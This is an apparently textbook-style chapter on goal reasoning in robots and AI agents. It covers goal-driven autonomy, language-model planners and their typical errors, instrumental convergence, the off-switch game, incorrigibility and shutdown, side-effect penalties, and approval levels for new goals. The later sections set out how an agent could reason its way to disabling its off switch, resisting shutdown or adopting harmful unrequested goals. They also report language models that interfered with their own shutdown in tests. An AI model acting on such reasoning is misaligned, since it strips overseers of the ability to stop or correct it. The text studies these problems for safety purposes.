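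Soar, John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom's software architecture for intelligent agents, creates subgoals when an agent can't determine how to proceed. If there are two cans on the table and the agent has no rule for choosing between them, it reaches an impasse. Its subgoal is then to resolve the impasse, perhaps by reading the labels. Aha describes a version for simulated aircraft, TacAir-Soar, which combined a hierarchy of goals drawn from military doctrine with rules for handling interruptions.

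### Responding to surprises

In classical planning, nothing monitors how the plan is going, and the agent can't change its goal. *Goal-driven autonomy* adds both abilities. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010) with a software agent called ARTUE, which they tested in a Navy training simulation.

The planner produces a plan π = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ together with a list of expectations χ = ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes the state the agent expects after action *a*ᵢ. Suppose an underwater vehicle is surveying the seabed and its plan includes no other vessels. The agent then goes through four steps:

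1. **Detect a discrepancy.** It compares what it observes after *a*ᵢ with χᵢ. The vehicle hears sonar pings that it did not expect.
2. **Explain it.** It looks for a cause that would account for the observation, such as a hostile vessel searching for it.
3. **Formulate a goal.** It uses the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state to generate a new goal, such as reaching a safe point.
4. **Choose among pending goals.** It compares the new goal with those it already has and passes one to the planner. If retreat has a higher priority, the survey waits.

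Whether a surprise justifies a new goal depends on how the robot explains it. If the vehicle hears only engine noise, it concludes that a vessel is nearby but has no evidence that the vessel is hostile, so it carries on. The first step also needs a suitable tolerance, since a robot that treats every small sensor error as a discrepancy will spend its time explaining these errors. In the vehicle that Aha describes, the planner predicts ranges of acceptable values instead of single numbers.

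Michael Cox expresses goal change as a function β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′, where *s* is the current state, *g* the current goal and *g*′ the goal the agent should pursue next. If the goal doesn't need to change, *g*′ is the same as *g*. Unlike the lookup table *F*(*s*), β depends on the current goal as well as the state. A ping could make a surveying vehicle retreat, while one sent to identify hostile vessels stays where it is. The surveying vehicle's current goal is then to retreat, so it can resume the survey later only if *s* includes the fact that the survey is unfinished. Goal-driven autonomy handles this by keeping a list of pending goals.

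### The goal lifecycle

Goal-driven autonomy does not represent the constraints on a goal or what to do with a goal whose plan has failed. Roberts and colleagues therefore proposed the *goal lifecycle*, in which the agent adds constraints as the goal moves through six stages, each leaving fewer ways the mission could unfold. If the goal is to survey a harbour, for example, the agent *formulates* it with its first constraints, such as a deadline, and *selects* it for pursuit. The agent then *expands* the goal by generating several plans, *commits* to one of them and *dispatches* that plan to be carried out. If all goes well, it marks the goal as *finished*.

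The agent records which constraints it received from an operator or another program and which it added itself, because it may drop its own without departing from its orders. For example, if an operator orders it to stay inside the harbour and it chooses the northern route, it may later drop that route but must still stay inside the harbour.

Roberts and colleagues illustrate what happens when a plan goes wrong with a vehicle that a water current pushes off its path. Leaving the preferred path breaks a soft constraint, and leaving a larger box around it would break a hard one. The vehicle can respond in several ways:

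| Response | What the agent changes | What the vehicle might do |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust | Its model of the world | Expect larger deviations from the path |
| Repair | Part of the plan | Allow more time |
| Re-expand | The whole plan | Work out a new route around an obstacle |
| Defer | When it pursues the goal | Wait for better conditions |
| Formulate | The goal itself | Abandon the destination for another goal |

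Only the last response replaces the operator's goal, though deferring a goal that has a deadline can amount to abandoning it. Aha reports that a version of the lifecycle helped two simulated vehicles complete more goals in a disaster-relief exercise when conditions were uncertain and changing. The vehicles had to survey an airport and office buildings, and each survey goal limited how much uncertainty could remain as time passed. The agent repaired or replaced the plan if a survey fell behind it but could still meet that limit, and dropped the goal as failed if the survey broke the limit.

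### Two early experiments

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) put goal-driven autonomy on a small underwater vehicle and gave it three goals: reach a starting point, survey a region and return to its launch point. A simulated surface vessel crossed the area during the trials. In some trials it made only engine noise, and in others it also sent out sonar pings. The underwater vehicle was supposed to retreat from the pings and resume the survey once they stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

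Even in the bay trials, the surface vessel was simulated, and the water was calm. Only three of the six trials there called for a retreat. A vehicle that failed to retreat 30% of the time would still pass all three 34% of the time (0.7³). The researchers had written the rule that pings mean retreat, so the trials tested whether the vehicle could apply the rule, not whether the rule was good. Fishing boats also use sonar, and a vehicle that treated every ping as hostile would abandon its survey whenever it heard one. Wilson and colleagues called the work preliminary and the scenario notional.

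The other experiment simulated long-range air combat. Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, built an agent that could change its goal when a plan was about to fail, when an enemy threatened it or when a better target appeared. Domain experts wrote the rules for these changes. Under these rules, for example, the agent changes its goal if an enemy aircraft turns to attack it from close range, but ignores the same manoeuvre from further away.

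Teams of four aircraft fought 200 battles in each comparison. The agent fought a copy of itself with all five main components simplified, and a scripted opponent that former pilots had helped design. The simplified copy also fought the scripted opponent.

| Battle | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent against the scripted opponent | 165 | 5 | 30 |
| Full agent against its simplified copy | 127 | 50 | 23 |
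| Simplified copy against the scripted opponent | 133 | 23 | 44 |

The last row makes the first weaker evidence for changing goals. The simplified copy noticed fewer surprises and always chose the nearest target, yet it still beat the scripted opponent easily. It could also still change its goals, so the experiment didn't compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't. The other simplifications also affected the comparison, because they restricted the copy's routes and made its predictions random.

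Neither experiment measured whether a commander would have approved each change of goal. The air-combat agent scored points for destroying aircraft and winning battles, so switching to an easier target could raise its score only if it led to more of either. A commander might have assigned the first target for a reason that the agent had not been given. In a separate study, fighter pilots who led one to three of the simulated aircraft said that the agent reduced their workload and were generally positive about it, but they were judging the agent as a whole. Aha, who worked on both projects, warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

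A later study also found that changing goals can be costly. Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, criticize their earlier agent for choosing its next goal without considering the rest of the mission. A vehicle might stop to investigate a passing ship and then lack the power to finish its survey. Their new agents instead choose a whole sequence of tasks *T*′, so as to

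maximise Σ *r*(*T*′), subject to Σ *c*ᵢ(*T*′) < *B*ᵢ for every *i*

Here *r*(*T*′) is the reward for a task, *c*ᵢ(*T*′) is its cost of type *i*, such as time or risk, and *B*ᵢ is the budget for that cost.

In five variations of a simulated mine search in Boston Harbor, all four goal-changing agents earned less reward than one that made a plan at the start and never revised it. But that agent ignored other vessels and went over its risk budget. Only one of the four stayed within the budget on average. Wilson and Aha suspect that this agent earned less because changing conditions kept invalidating its plans before it could complete them.

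### Language models as planners

A language-model planner receives a request, usually with camera images and a list of the robot's skills, and writes the next steps. Da Mota Bruno and colleagues' system first sorts each request into one of 28 categories, such as fetching an object for the speaker. It then loads a general plan for that category, like a hierarchical planner's recipe, and fills in the details one step at a time. For the cola request, it produced five steps: go to the dining table, detect the cola, grasp it, return to the person and pass it over.

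When the same model received all the instructions in a single prompt, it left out the return trip, so the robot would have let go of the can at the table. STRIPS could not have made this mistake with the action descriptions above, because they allow a handover only when the robot is with the person. A language model may have learned the same condition, but nothing forces it to check its plan against that condition.

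On 100 randomly generated commands, splitting the work into two stages raised the share of correct plans from 7% to 33% for Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and from 81% to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers supplied the correct category in the two-stage tests, so the 33% and 88% are best-case figures. They then tried ten tasks on a Toyota robot. All ten plans were correct, but the robot completed only six tasks. In one failure, it didn't recognize a bottle of green tea, and in another it couldn't identify a person by shirt colour in time.

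Language models can also supply knowledge that a request leaves implicit. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares π₀.₅, a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, with a language-model planner called Pigey. Both did well when the request named an object. When the robot had to work out which object was meant, such as glue for fixing a mug, π₀.₅ failed in all 20 trials and Pigey succeeded in all 20.

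Longer tasks are harder. *LADDER* (2026) tests robots on tasks with one to ten subgoals, each of which is to move one object. In simulation, the researchers gave a learned controller either the whole instruction or one subgoal at a time. To supply the subgoals one at a time, a language model divided up the task and checked camera images to see whether the robot had completed each one.

| Number of subgoals | Whole instruction at once | One subgoal at a time, with checks |
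|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.3% |

If the controller had an independent 85.4% chance of completing each subgoal, it would complete two of them 73% of the time and five of them 45% of the time. Its actual results were far worse, so independent failures adding up can't fully explain them. The controller had learned mostly from short tasks and handled longer instructions poorly. Dividing the task into subgoals helped a great deal, but the robot often spent so long retrying early subgoals that it never reached the later ones.

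Failures rarely came from working out the wrong subgoals. The best models divided instructions correctly in 93.1% of cases, but they were worse at tracking where objects were, with at most 70.8% of answers fully correct. Even when the simulator supplied the right subgoals and reported when each was complete, the learned controllers finished fewer than 30% of all tasks. The best system in *LADDER* completed 62.0%. It let GPT-6 Astra call simple movement tools one at a time, with a new image after each call, but it also had perfect depth information from the simulator.

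A strong model may not need a separate list of subgoals. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the points the robot's hand should move through and succeeded in 737 of 800 trials, or 92.1%. Another system that used the model only as a planner scored 79.1% on the same benchmark, though the two also differed in other ways. Speed is a bigger obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team needed 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, for 30 seconds of simulated walking. The calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulator paused repeatedly to wait for them. Google DeepMind reduces such delays in Gemini Robotics ER 2 by having the planner work on the next step while another model controls the robot's movements.

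### Typical errors

Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, ran three kinds of planner through 1,350 simulated household tasks, such as putting away groceries or preparing a table for guests. All three used GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, completed 45.3% of its tasks. VLM-TAMP, in which the model writes subgoals and a symbolic planner finds the actions, completed 32%. Tru-POMDP, which keeps a list of guesses about the goal and where things are, completed 33%. The errors differed considerably:

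| Share of runs with this error | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moved an object to where the task needed it | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| Left out a required action | 20.4% | 32.7% | 24.4% |
| Put an object in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Tried an action before its preconditions held | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |

VLM-TAMP rarely attempted an action too early, as expected, since its symbolic planner checks preconditions. But it sometimes completed every subgoal on its list and stopped with the task unfinished, because it never compared the result with the original request. When an object was missing from the house, ReAct sometimes kept searching places it had already checked instead of stopping.

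Checking each subgoal before moving on prevents many errors. In *LADDER*, systems that did not check abandoned between 32.6% and 43.4% of subgoals too early, while visual checks reduced this to 3.4%. The checks can be wrong, though. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models sometimes judged a task complete when they had failed. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that misunderstandings are especially hard to catch. If a robot wrongly interprets "the cup" as the blue one, it expects to end up holding the blue cup. When it does, it finds no discrepancy and never begins the remaining three steps of goal-driven autonomy.

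### Goals that nobody asked for

All of these planners start from a request. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) write in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that current AI agents still depend on outside instructions and can't maintain their own goals over long periods. Rolf and Crook consider what might happen if robots could take the initiative, but they don't argue that anyone should build such robots.

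Their robot pursues whatever it predicts will score highest on its values. It makes these predictions with a value function, which estimates how much future reward the robot can expect from a given state, even one it has never experienced. So the robot might bake a cake unasked because it expects its owner to be grateful. It may then use ingredients the owner was saving, or bake something a visitor is allergic to.

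In a darker example, the robot notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner. It predicts that the owner would be happier if the dog were quiet, so it sets out to silence the dog, perhaps injuring or killing it. The robot might fail to foresee that its action will hurt the dog, or it might foresee the harm and attach no importance to it. If it has learned only how its owner reacts to noise, it has no reason to prefer a harmless way of quieting the dog to a lethal one.

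Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, give a mathematical account of how a goal can emerge from rewards. They show that any reward function can be written in the form

*r*(*c*, *a*) = −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *e*_c(*c*) + *e*_a(*a*)

where *c* is the situation and *a* the robot's action. The function *h* picks out the goal in that situation, *f* describes the outcome of the action, and the first term penalizes the distance between the two. The remaining terms cover rewards that depend only on the situation or only on the action.

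Suppose a robot earns rewards for setting the table, but nobody tells it what counts as a good job. With four guests, it earns −1 for three plates, 0 for four and −4 for six. With two guests, it does best with two plates. These rewards all fit one rule, in which the penalty is the square of the difference between the number of plates and the number of guests. If the robot learns this rule, it has acquired the goal of putting out one plate per guest. Rolf and Asada demonstrated the idea with a reaching task, in which an agent received rewards only for visually striking scenes and learned to treat objects as things to reach for.

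### Which goals stay closest to the designer's intent

Rolf and Crook argue that subgoals derived by decomposing a goal necessarily stay within a system's design parameters, because a designer specified the original goal. This is largely right. Every subgoal in the cola plan serves the request, so if the person says "never mind", the robot can drop them all. A classical planner also chooses from actions that its designers listed, so it can't decide to buy a cola if nobody gave it an action for buying things.

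A robot that takes the initiative has no request to check its goal against. Its predictions are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and choosing the option that looks best makes this problem worse. Suppose the robot considers 20 new ways to please its owner. Each is worth 5 points, but the robot's prediction for each is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 too low. At least one prediction will almost certainly be 8, so the robot will pick an option that it overrates. If some options are harmful, those whose harm it has missed will look best.

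The contrast weakens when the request is broad. If the owner says "keep me happy this evening", a planner can decompose that request into both the cake and the silent dog. Rolf and Crook's robot does much the same without a request, since it adopts the cake as a goal only because it predicts that the cake will score well on its value function. In that sense the cake is also a subgoal, but the goal above it rules out fewer options than the goal above the trip to the table.

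Specific requests can also lead to unsafe subgoals, as when the household robot carries out an explicit instruction by taking cash from somewhere other than its owner's account. Designers of early planners avoided many such problems by giving them only a few actions, but that protection shrinks as language models write steps in ordinary language or control a robot's hand directly. A robot can also finish its subgoals without completing the original task, as happened with VLM-TAMP.

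Some goals that nobody requested are what a designer would want. Rolf and Crook mention a teaching robot that sees a child in danger and acts to prevent harm. The underwater vehicle's retreat was not a step in surveying the seabed, so a vehicle that only decomposed its orders would have kept surveying while the pings continued. The designers had planned a response to hostile vessels but not to fishing boats, so a retreat from a fishing boat would follow their rule but defeat their purpose.

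## Harmful subgoals that follow from harmless goals

The underwater vehicle might flee a fishing boat because its designers wrote a poor rule. But a robot can also reach a harmful subgoal by reasoning soundly from a harmless goal. A planner like STRIPS turns unmet preconditions into subgoals. Being switched on is a precondition of every action a robot takes, though designers rarely write it down. If the planner represents this precondition and somebody is about to switch the robot off, staying on becomes a subgoal, just as going to the table did.

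A robot that uses means-end reasoning judges a step only by whether it helps to reach the goal. Going to the table and locking the door so that no one can switch the robot off both make it more likely that the cola arrives, but the person who asked for the cola would approve of the first step and object to the second.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell gives the best-known example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). Even without a built-in survival instinct, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

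Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, its expected score is 0.98 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The robot would disable the switch even if the chance were one in a million, because doing so doesn't lower its score.

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions against modification, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro calls them drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the word misleading, since most people have no drive to file their tax returns but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

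Bostrom's version is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some subgoals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. Energy, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, so even an agent that only calculates digits of pi has a use for more computers. (The thesis also covers keeping one's final goal, since an agent that loses its goal will probably stop working towards it.)

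### What the argument assumes

A robot's incentive to pursue these subgoals depends partly on how far into the future its goal extends. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. A robot that is supposed to bring coffee every morning for years would lose much more by being switched off. If the 2% risk is of being switched off for good before the first of 1,000 coffees, disabling the switch saves 20 coffees on average, compared with 0.02 for the robot that delivers only one. A penalty equal to 5 coffees for touching the switch would deter the single-coffee robot but not the long-term one.

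The robot must also be able to plan and carry out the harmful subgoal. A robot vacuum cleaner with no arm and no representation of its off switch can't plan to disable the switch, but a humanoid controlled by a language model might. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways to gather and use resources may not find it worthwhile to acquire more.

Finally, the goal has to outweigh everything its author left unmentioned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual arguments don't establish this. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. The usefulness of a subgoal therefore doesn't show that an agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so however much that harms people.

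LeCun similarly said that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell replied that companies already deploy systems with the wrong objective, and cited Facebook's maximisation of clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had since changed that objective, as people normally do when they see bad effects. They disagreed mainly about whether people would always notice a bad goal and correct it in time, which is harder if the machine has a reason to resist correction.

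Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to take them as literally as the coffee robot does. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that a model can supply constraints its user left out. But GPT-4o was only answering a question about an obviously monstrous plan, and a model may behave differently when a shortcut turns up in the middle of a task. In Gray Swan's tests, software agents built on much newer models sometimes took such shortcuts. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* also lists several language models that have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

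### Whether most goals favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to prove that the tendency is general. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and others, which compares what is best under different assignments of rewards to outcomes. For example, suppose that being off is one outcome, and a robot that stays on can choose among three others. If the four outcomes receive four different rewards at random, being off gets the highest reward in only a quarter of cases, so a robot that maximises its reward stays on in the other three quarters. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes, it would stay on 99% of the time.

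Thorstad replies that designers don't assign rewards at random. There may be one way to help an old lady across the road and many ways to harm her, but that hardly affects what a decent person is likely to do. Counting states can also favour harmless behaviour. Designers could replace the single "off" state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the robot does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make robots safe by telling them about Dreamland, or we can't learn much about what a real robot will do by counting states.

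Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Under several definitions of "wider", an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way. An agent that is happy with most outcomes needs the power to avoid a few bad ones, while one that is hard to please needs the power to bring about a few good ones, so nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which no household robot has.

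An off switch is a simpler case. If the robot gives up nothing by disabling the switch and can still turn itself off, it can do everything it could do before, without the risk that someone else will turn it off. By Tarsney's measure, this increases the robot's power. But this comparison treats the person's decision to press the switch as a random event, like a power cut.

### The off-switch game

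People usually press a robot's off switch for a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the group that developed inverse reward design, builds a model on this fact. In the model, a robot tries to maximise the value of its actions to a person but is unsure what that value is. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

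Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) | 1 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let a reliable person decide | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Let a person decide who errs one time in ten | 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × (−20) | 5.7 |

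The robot does best by deferring, even to the person who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define its incentive to do so as

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where *U* is the action's value to the person and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows it. With the reliable person, Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. The researchers prove that Δ is never negative if the person allows exactly those actions that are worth at least 0, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the person tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth half of 1, and the robot would act at once. The robot leaves its switch alone because the person's decision tells it something about the action.

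Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +1. It expects the fallible person to stop the action by mistake one time in ten, so deferring is worth 0.9 and acting is worth 1, and the robot acts. The action's expected value is the same as before, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the robot's certainty. In the first example, with the same fallible person, the robot would stop deferring once it was more than about 95% sure that the action was worth +10. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for several models of human error, and warns against building robots on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

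Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also found in simulations that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible.

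### Robots with a wrong model of the person

The robot in the game defers because it calculates that deferring is better, so a mistake in the calculation can remove its reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a robot that has a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 for half of people and −50 for the other half. In one robot in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot computes +54 where the true value is −50.

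The faulty robot is uncertain what the person wants, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. It might learn from an order to shut down which kind of person it is dealing with, but it would take the risky action either way, so it ignores the order. One robot in ten is faulty and half of all people lose 50 from the risky action, so faulty robots cause this loss in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average result would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

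Carey then considers a robot that automatically obeys shutdown orders, regardless of what it calculates. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. In a physical robot, an emergency stop can force a shutdown by cutting power to the motors without involving the planner. The stop fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the stop works, and Carey's faulty robot avoids them when it can.

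Designers could try to remove the robot's motive to resist shutdown by rewarding it for being shut down. If the reward is large, even a robot without faults shuts down instead of doing its job. A more careful version gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it should have no preference either way. But if it could gain even slightly by taking the shutdown button apart and reusing the pieces, it would.

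In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the agent designers want as one that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes replacing the single reward with separate rewards for safety that take priority over the reward for the task.

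A robot may also have the right model and still have trouble learning from the person. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines a software assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because she would refuse in the 10% of cases where the value is negative, which average −5. But Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. If it mishears more than about one answer in 80, booking without asking is the better choice.

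The result also changes when the robot knows something that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found that an AI in this position sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person it is helping is perfectly rational. For example, a robot that leaves the table half laid because it has seen a pan catch fire in the next room might expect its owner, who hasn't seen the fire, to switch it off. Garber and colleagues also found that allowing limited communication between the two can make the AI defer less.

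### Limits on the goal itself

Designers can also change the goal so that harmful subgoals serve it less well. They can bound it, for example by giving the cleaning robot a target of 10 units of dirt, but the robot could still gain by weighing the dirt again to check the amount. Bostrom adds that an agent told to make 32 paperclips could even acquire more resources for such checks, as long as doing so had no downside for it.

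A small penalty for effort would stop the robot from recounting endlessly. Suppose success is worth 100 points, the robot has a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each recount cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first recount adds 0.9 points to the robot's expected score, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the robot loses 0.05 points for each recount, it recounts twice and stops.

A time limit shortens the period a robot plans for. If its score counts only what happens before 6 p.m., the robot has no reason to stay on afterwards or to stockpile supplies for the next day. But it still has a reason to avoid being switched off at 5 p.m. It also gains nothing from preventing harm that comes after the deadline, so it might leave a tap running at 5:59 and cause a flood later.

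Another approach is to penalise side effects, so that the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone. The simplest penalty counts every difference from how things were at the start, but this works badly where things change by themselves. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, instead penalise changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals:

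*R*ₐᵤₚ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue the *i*th of *n* other goals from then on. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the coffee robot has one such goal, on which it could score 10 if it did nothing now. Smashing a vase would lower this to 6, and disabling its off switch would raise it to 12. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for smashing the vase and 1 for disabling the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is far more than the 0.02 that the robot would gain by doing so for a single coffee. The formula therefore discourages gaining power as well as doing damage, provided that the robot's estimates account for the chance of being switched off.

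Turner and colleagues tested the method on software agents in SafeLife, a game played on a large grid of living and dead cells. The agents earned reward for tasks such as growing grey cells in marked places, and the researchers counted disturbance to green cells as a side effect. They used a single extra goal, which a program derived from random exploration. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 11% more reward than an otherwise similar agent without one and caused 61% fewer side effects. An agent penalised for every difference from the starting grid usually earned no reward.

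Results were weaker in the other three tasks. In one, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in another the agent earned less reward than without it. When λ, the strength of the penalty, was high enough, the agent stopped moving entirely.

The formula also has a loophole because, as Turner and colleagues note, it penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. Turning on a tap is easy to reverse, so the coffee robot receives almost no penalty for it. At the next step, the formula compares walking away with doing nothing. The tap keeps running in both cases, so walking away adds no penalty. The robot can therefore flood the kitchen without taking any action that the formula penalises heavily.

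## Who may approve a changed goal

No penalty formula catches every harmful subgoal, such as one that could flood the kitchen, so designers may also want a person to check a new goal before the robot acts on it. But a robot that asked permission just to turn on a tap would be a nuisance, so designers have to decide which goals it may adopt on its own and who may approve the rest.

### Four levels of permission

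Suppose a security robot on night patrol finds water dripping through the archive ceiling. It could propose several new goals, and its designers could allow it a different amount of freedom with each.

| What the robot may do | Example | Delay | If it loses contact | Work for the supervisor | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the goal freely, within set bounds | Photograph the leak from several angles | None | It carries on | None | Could grow, since nobody is told |
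| Adopt the goal and report it | Stay in the archive and skip the rest of the round | None | It carries on, but nobody reads the report | Reading reports | Whatever happens before the supervisor steps in |
| Wait for approval | Shut off the building's water | Until the supervisor answers | It can't act | A decision each time | Low, if the supervisor spots the mistake |
| Never adopt the goal | Break down a locked door to reach the pipe | None | No difference | None | The loss when breaking the door would have been right |

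An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between delay and error. Suppose the leak does $100 of damage a minute. In nine cases out of ten, shutting off the water stops it. In the tenth, rainwater is coming through the roof, and shutting off the supply only cuts the cooling to a server room, which does $20,000 of damage. If the supervisor always recognizes the tenth case, asking first saves an average of 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000. Each minute of waiting costs an average of 0.9 × $100 = $90. The robot should therefore ask if it expects an answer within about 22 minutes.

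Now suppose the servers can run for ten minutes without cooling, and the supervisor reads every report within five minutes. The robot should shut off the water at once and report it, because the supervisor can turn the water back on before a mistake does any harm. How quickly people can undo a goal's effects matters as much as how likely the goal is to be wrong.

Approval also takes the supervisor's attention. If one person oversees 20 robots and each proposes three goals an hour, a request arrives every minute on average. At 45 seconds per request, the supervisor has 15 minutes an hour left for everything else and will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Approvals given this way would offer little protection, and the robots would still have to wait for them.

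Waiting for approval works worst when the robot can't get an answer. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, a 2009 paper by Schermerhorn and Scheutz on teams of people and robots, describes a robot that has noticed its mission is going wrong and has worked out a remedy, but can't reach its team leader for permission. The mission may fail if the robot waits, but acting may upset a plan it doesn't know about.

A supervisor can avoid part of this problem by approving some goals in advance, for example with the order "If you find a leak and I don't answer within 20 minutes, shut off the water." The robot then has permission to act when contact fails, although the supervisor gave that permission without seeing the leak. Like any exactly specified goal, advance approval covers only situations that somebody thought of.

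### Recording where a goal came from

*Goal provenance* is a record of where each of a robot's goals came from. For the goal of shutting off the water, the record might show that the robot proposed it at 2:14 a.m. after detecting water on the floor, that the goal serves the supervisor's standing order to protect the building, and that the supervisor approved it at 2:19.

The robot can use this record to drop goals that have lost their purpose. If the supervisor reports that a plumber has fixed the leak, the robot can find and drop every goal that depended on the leak. The record also helps determine who may change a goal. As with constraints in the goal lifecycle, the robot may drop a goal it set for itself but needs the supervisor's permission to drop one the supervisor set.

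After an accident, investigators can use the record to find out whether a person asked for the goal, the robot derived it, or somebody approved it, but not whether the goal was a good one. If the robot mistook condensation for a leak, the record will contain the same mistake. The robot also has to identify people reliably, or a visitor could get it to record a request as the owner's.

### Autonomy that depends on trust

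The level of permission can vary. *Goal Reasoning and Trusted Autonomy* (Johnson, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) discusses robots that adapt their autonomy to how much their operator trusts them. Robots can't observe trust directly, so they have to estimate it from what the operator does. They can count each task the operator lets them finish as evidence of trust, and each failure or interruption as evidence against it.

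Suppose a robot gains a point for each finished task, loses one for each interruption, and may report goals instead of asking about them while it has at least 10 points. After 14 finished tasks and 3 interruptions, it has 11 points and can stop asking. Two more interruptions would bring it down to 9, and it would have to ask again.

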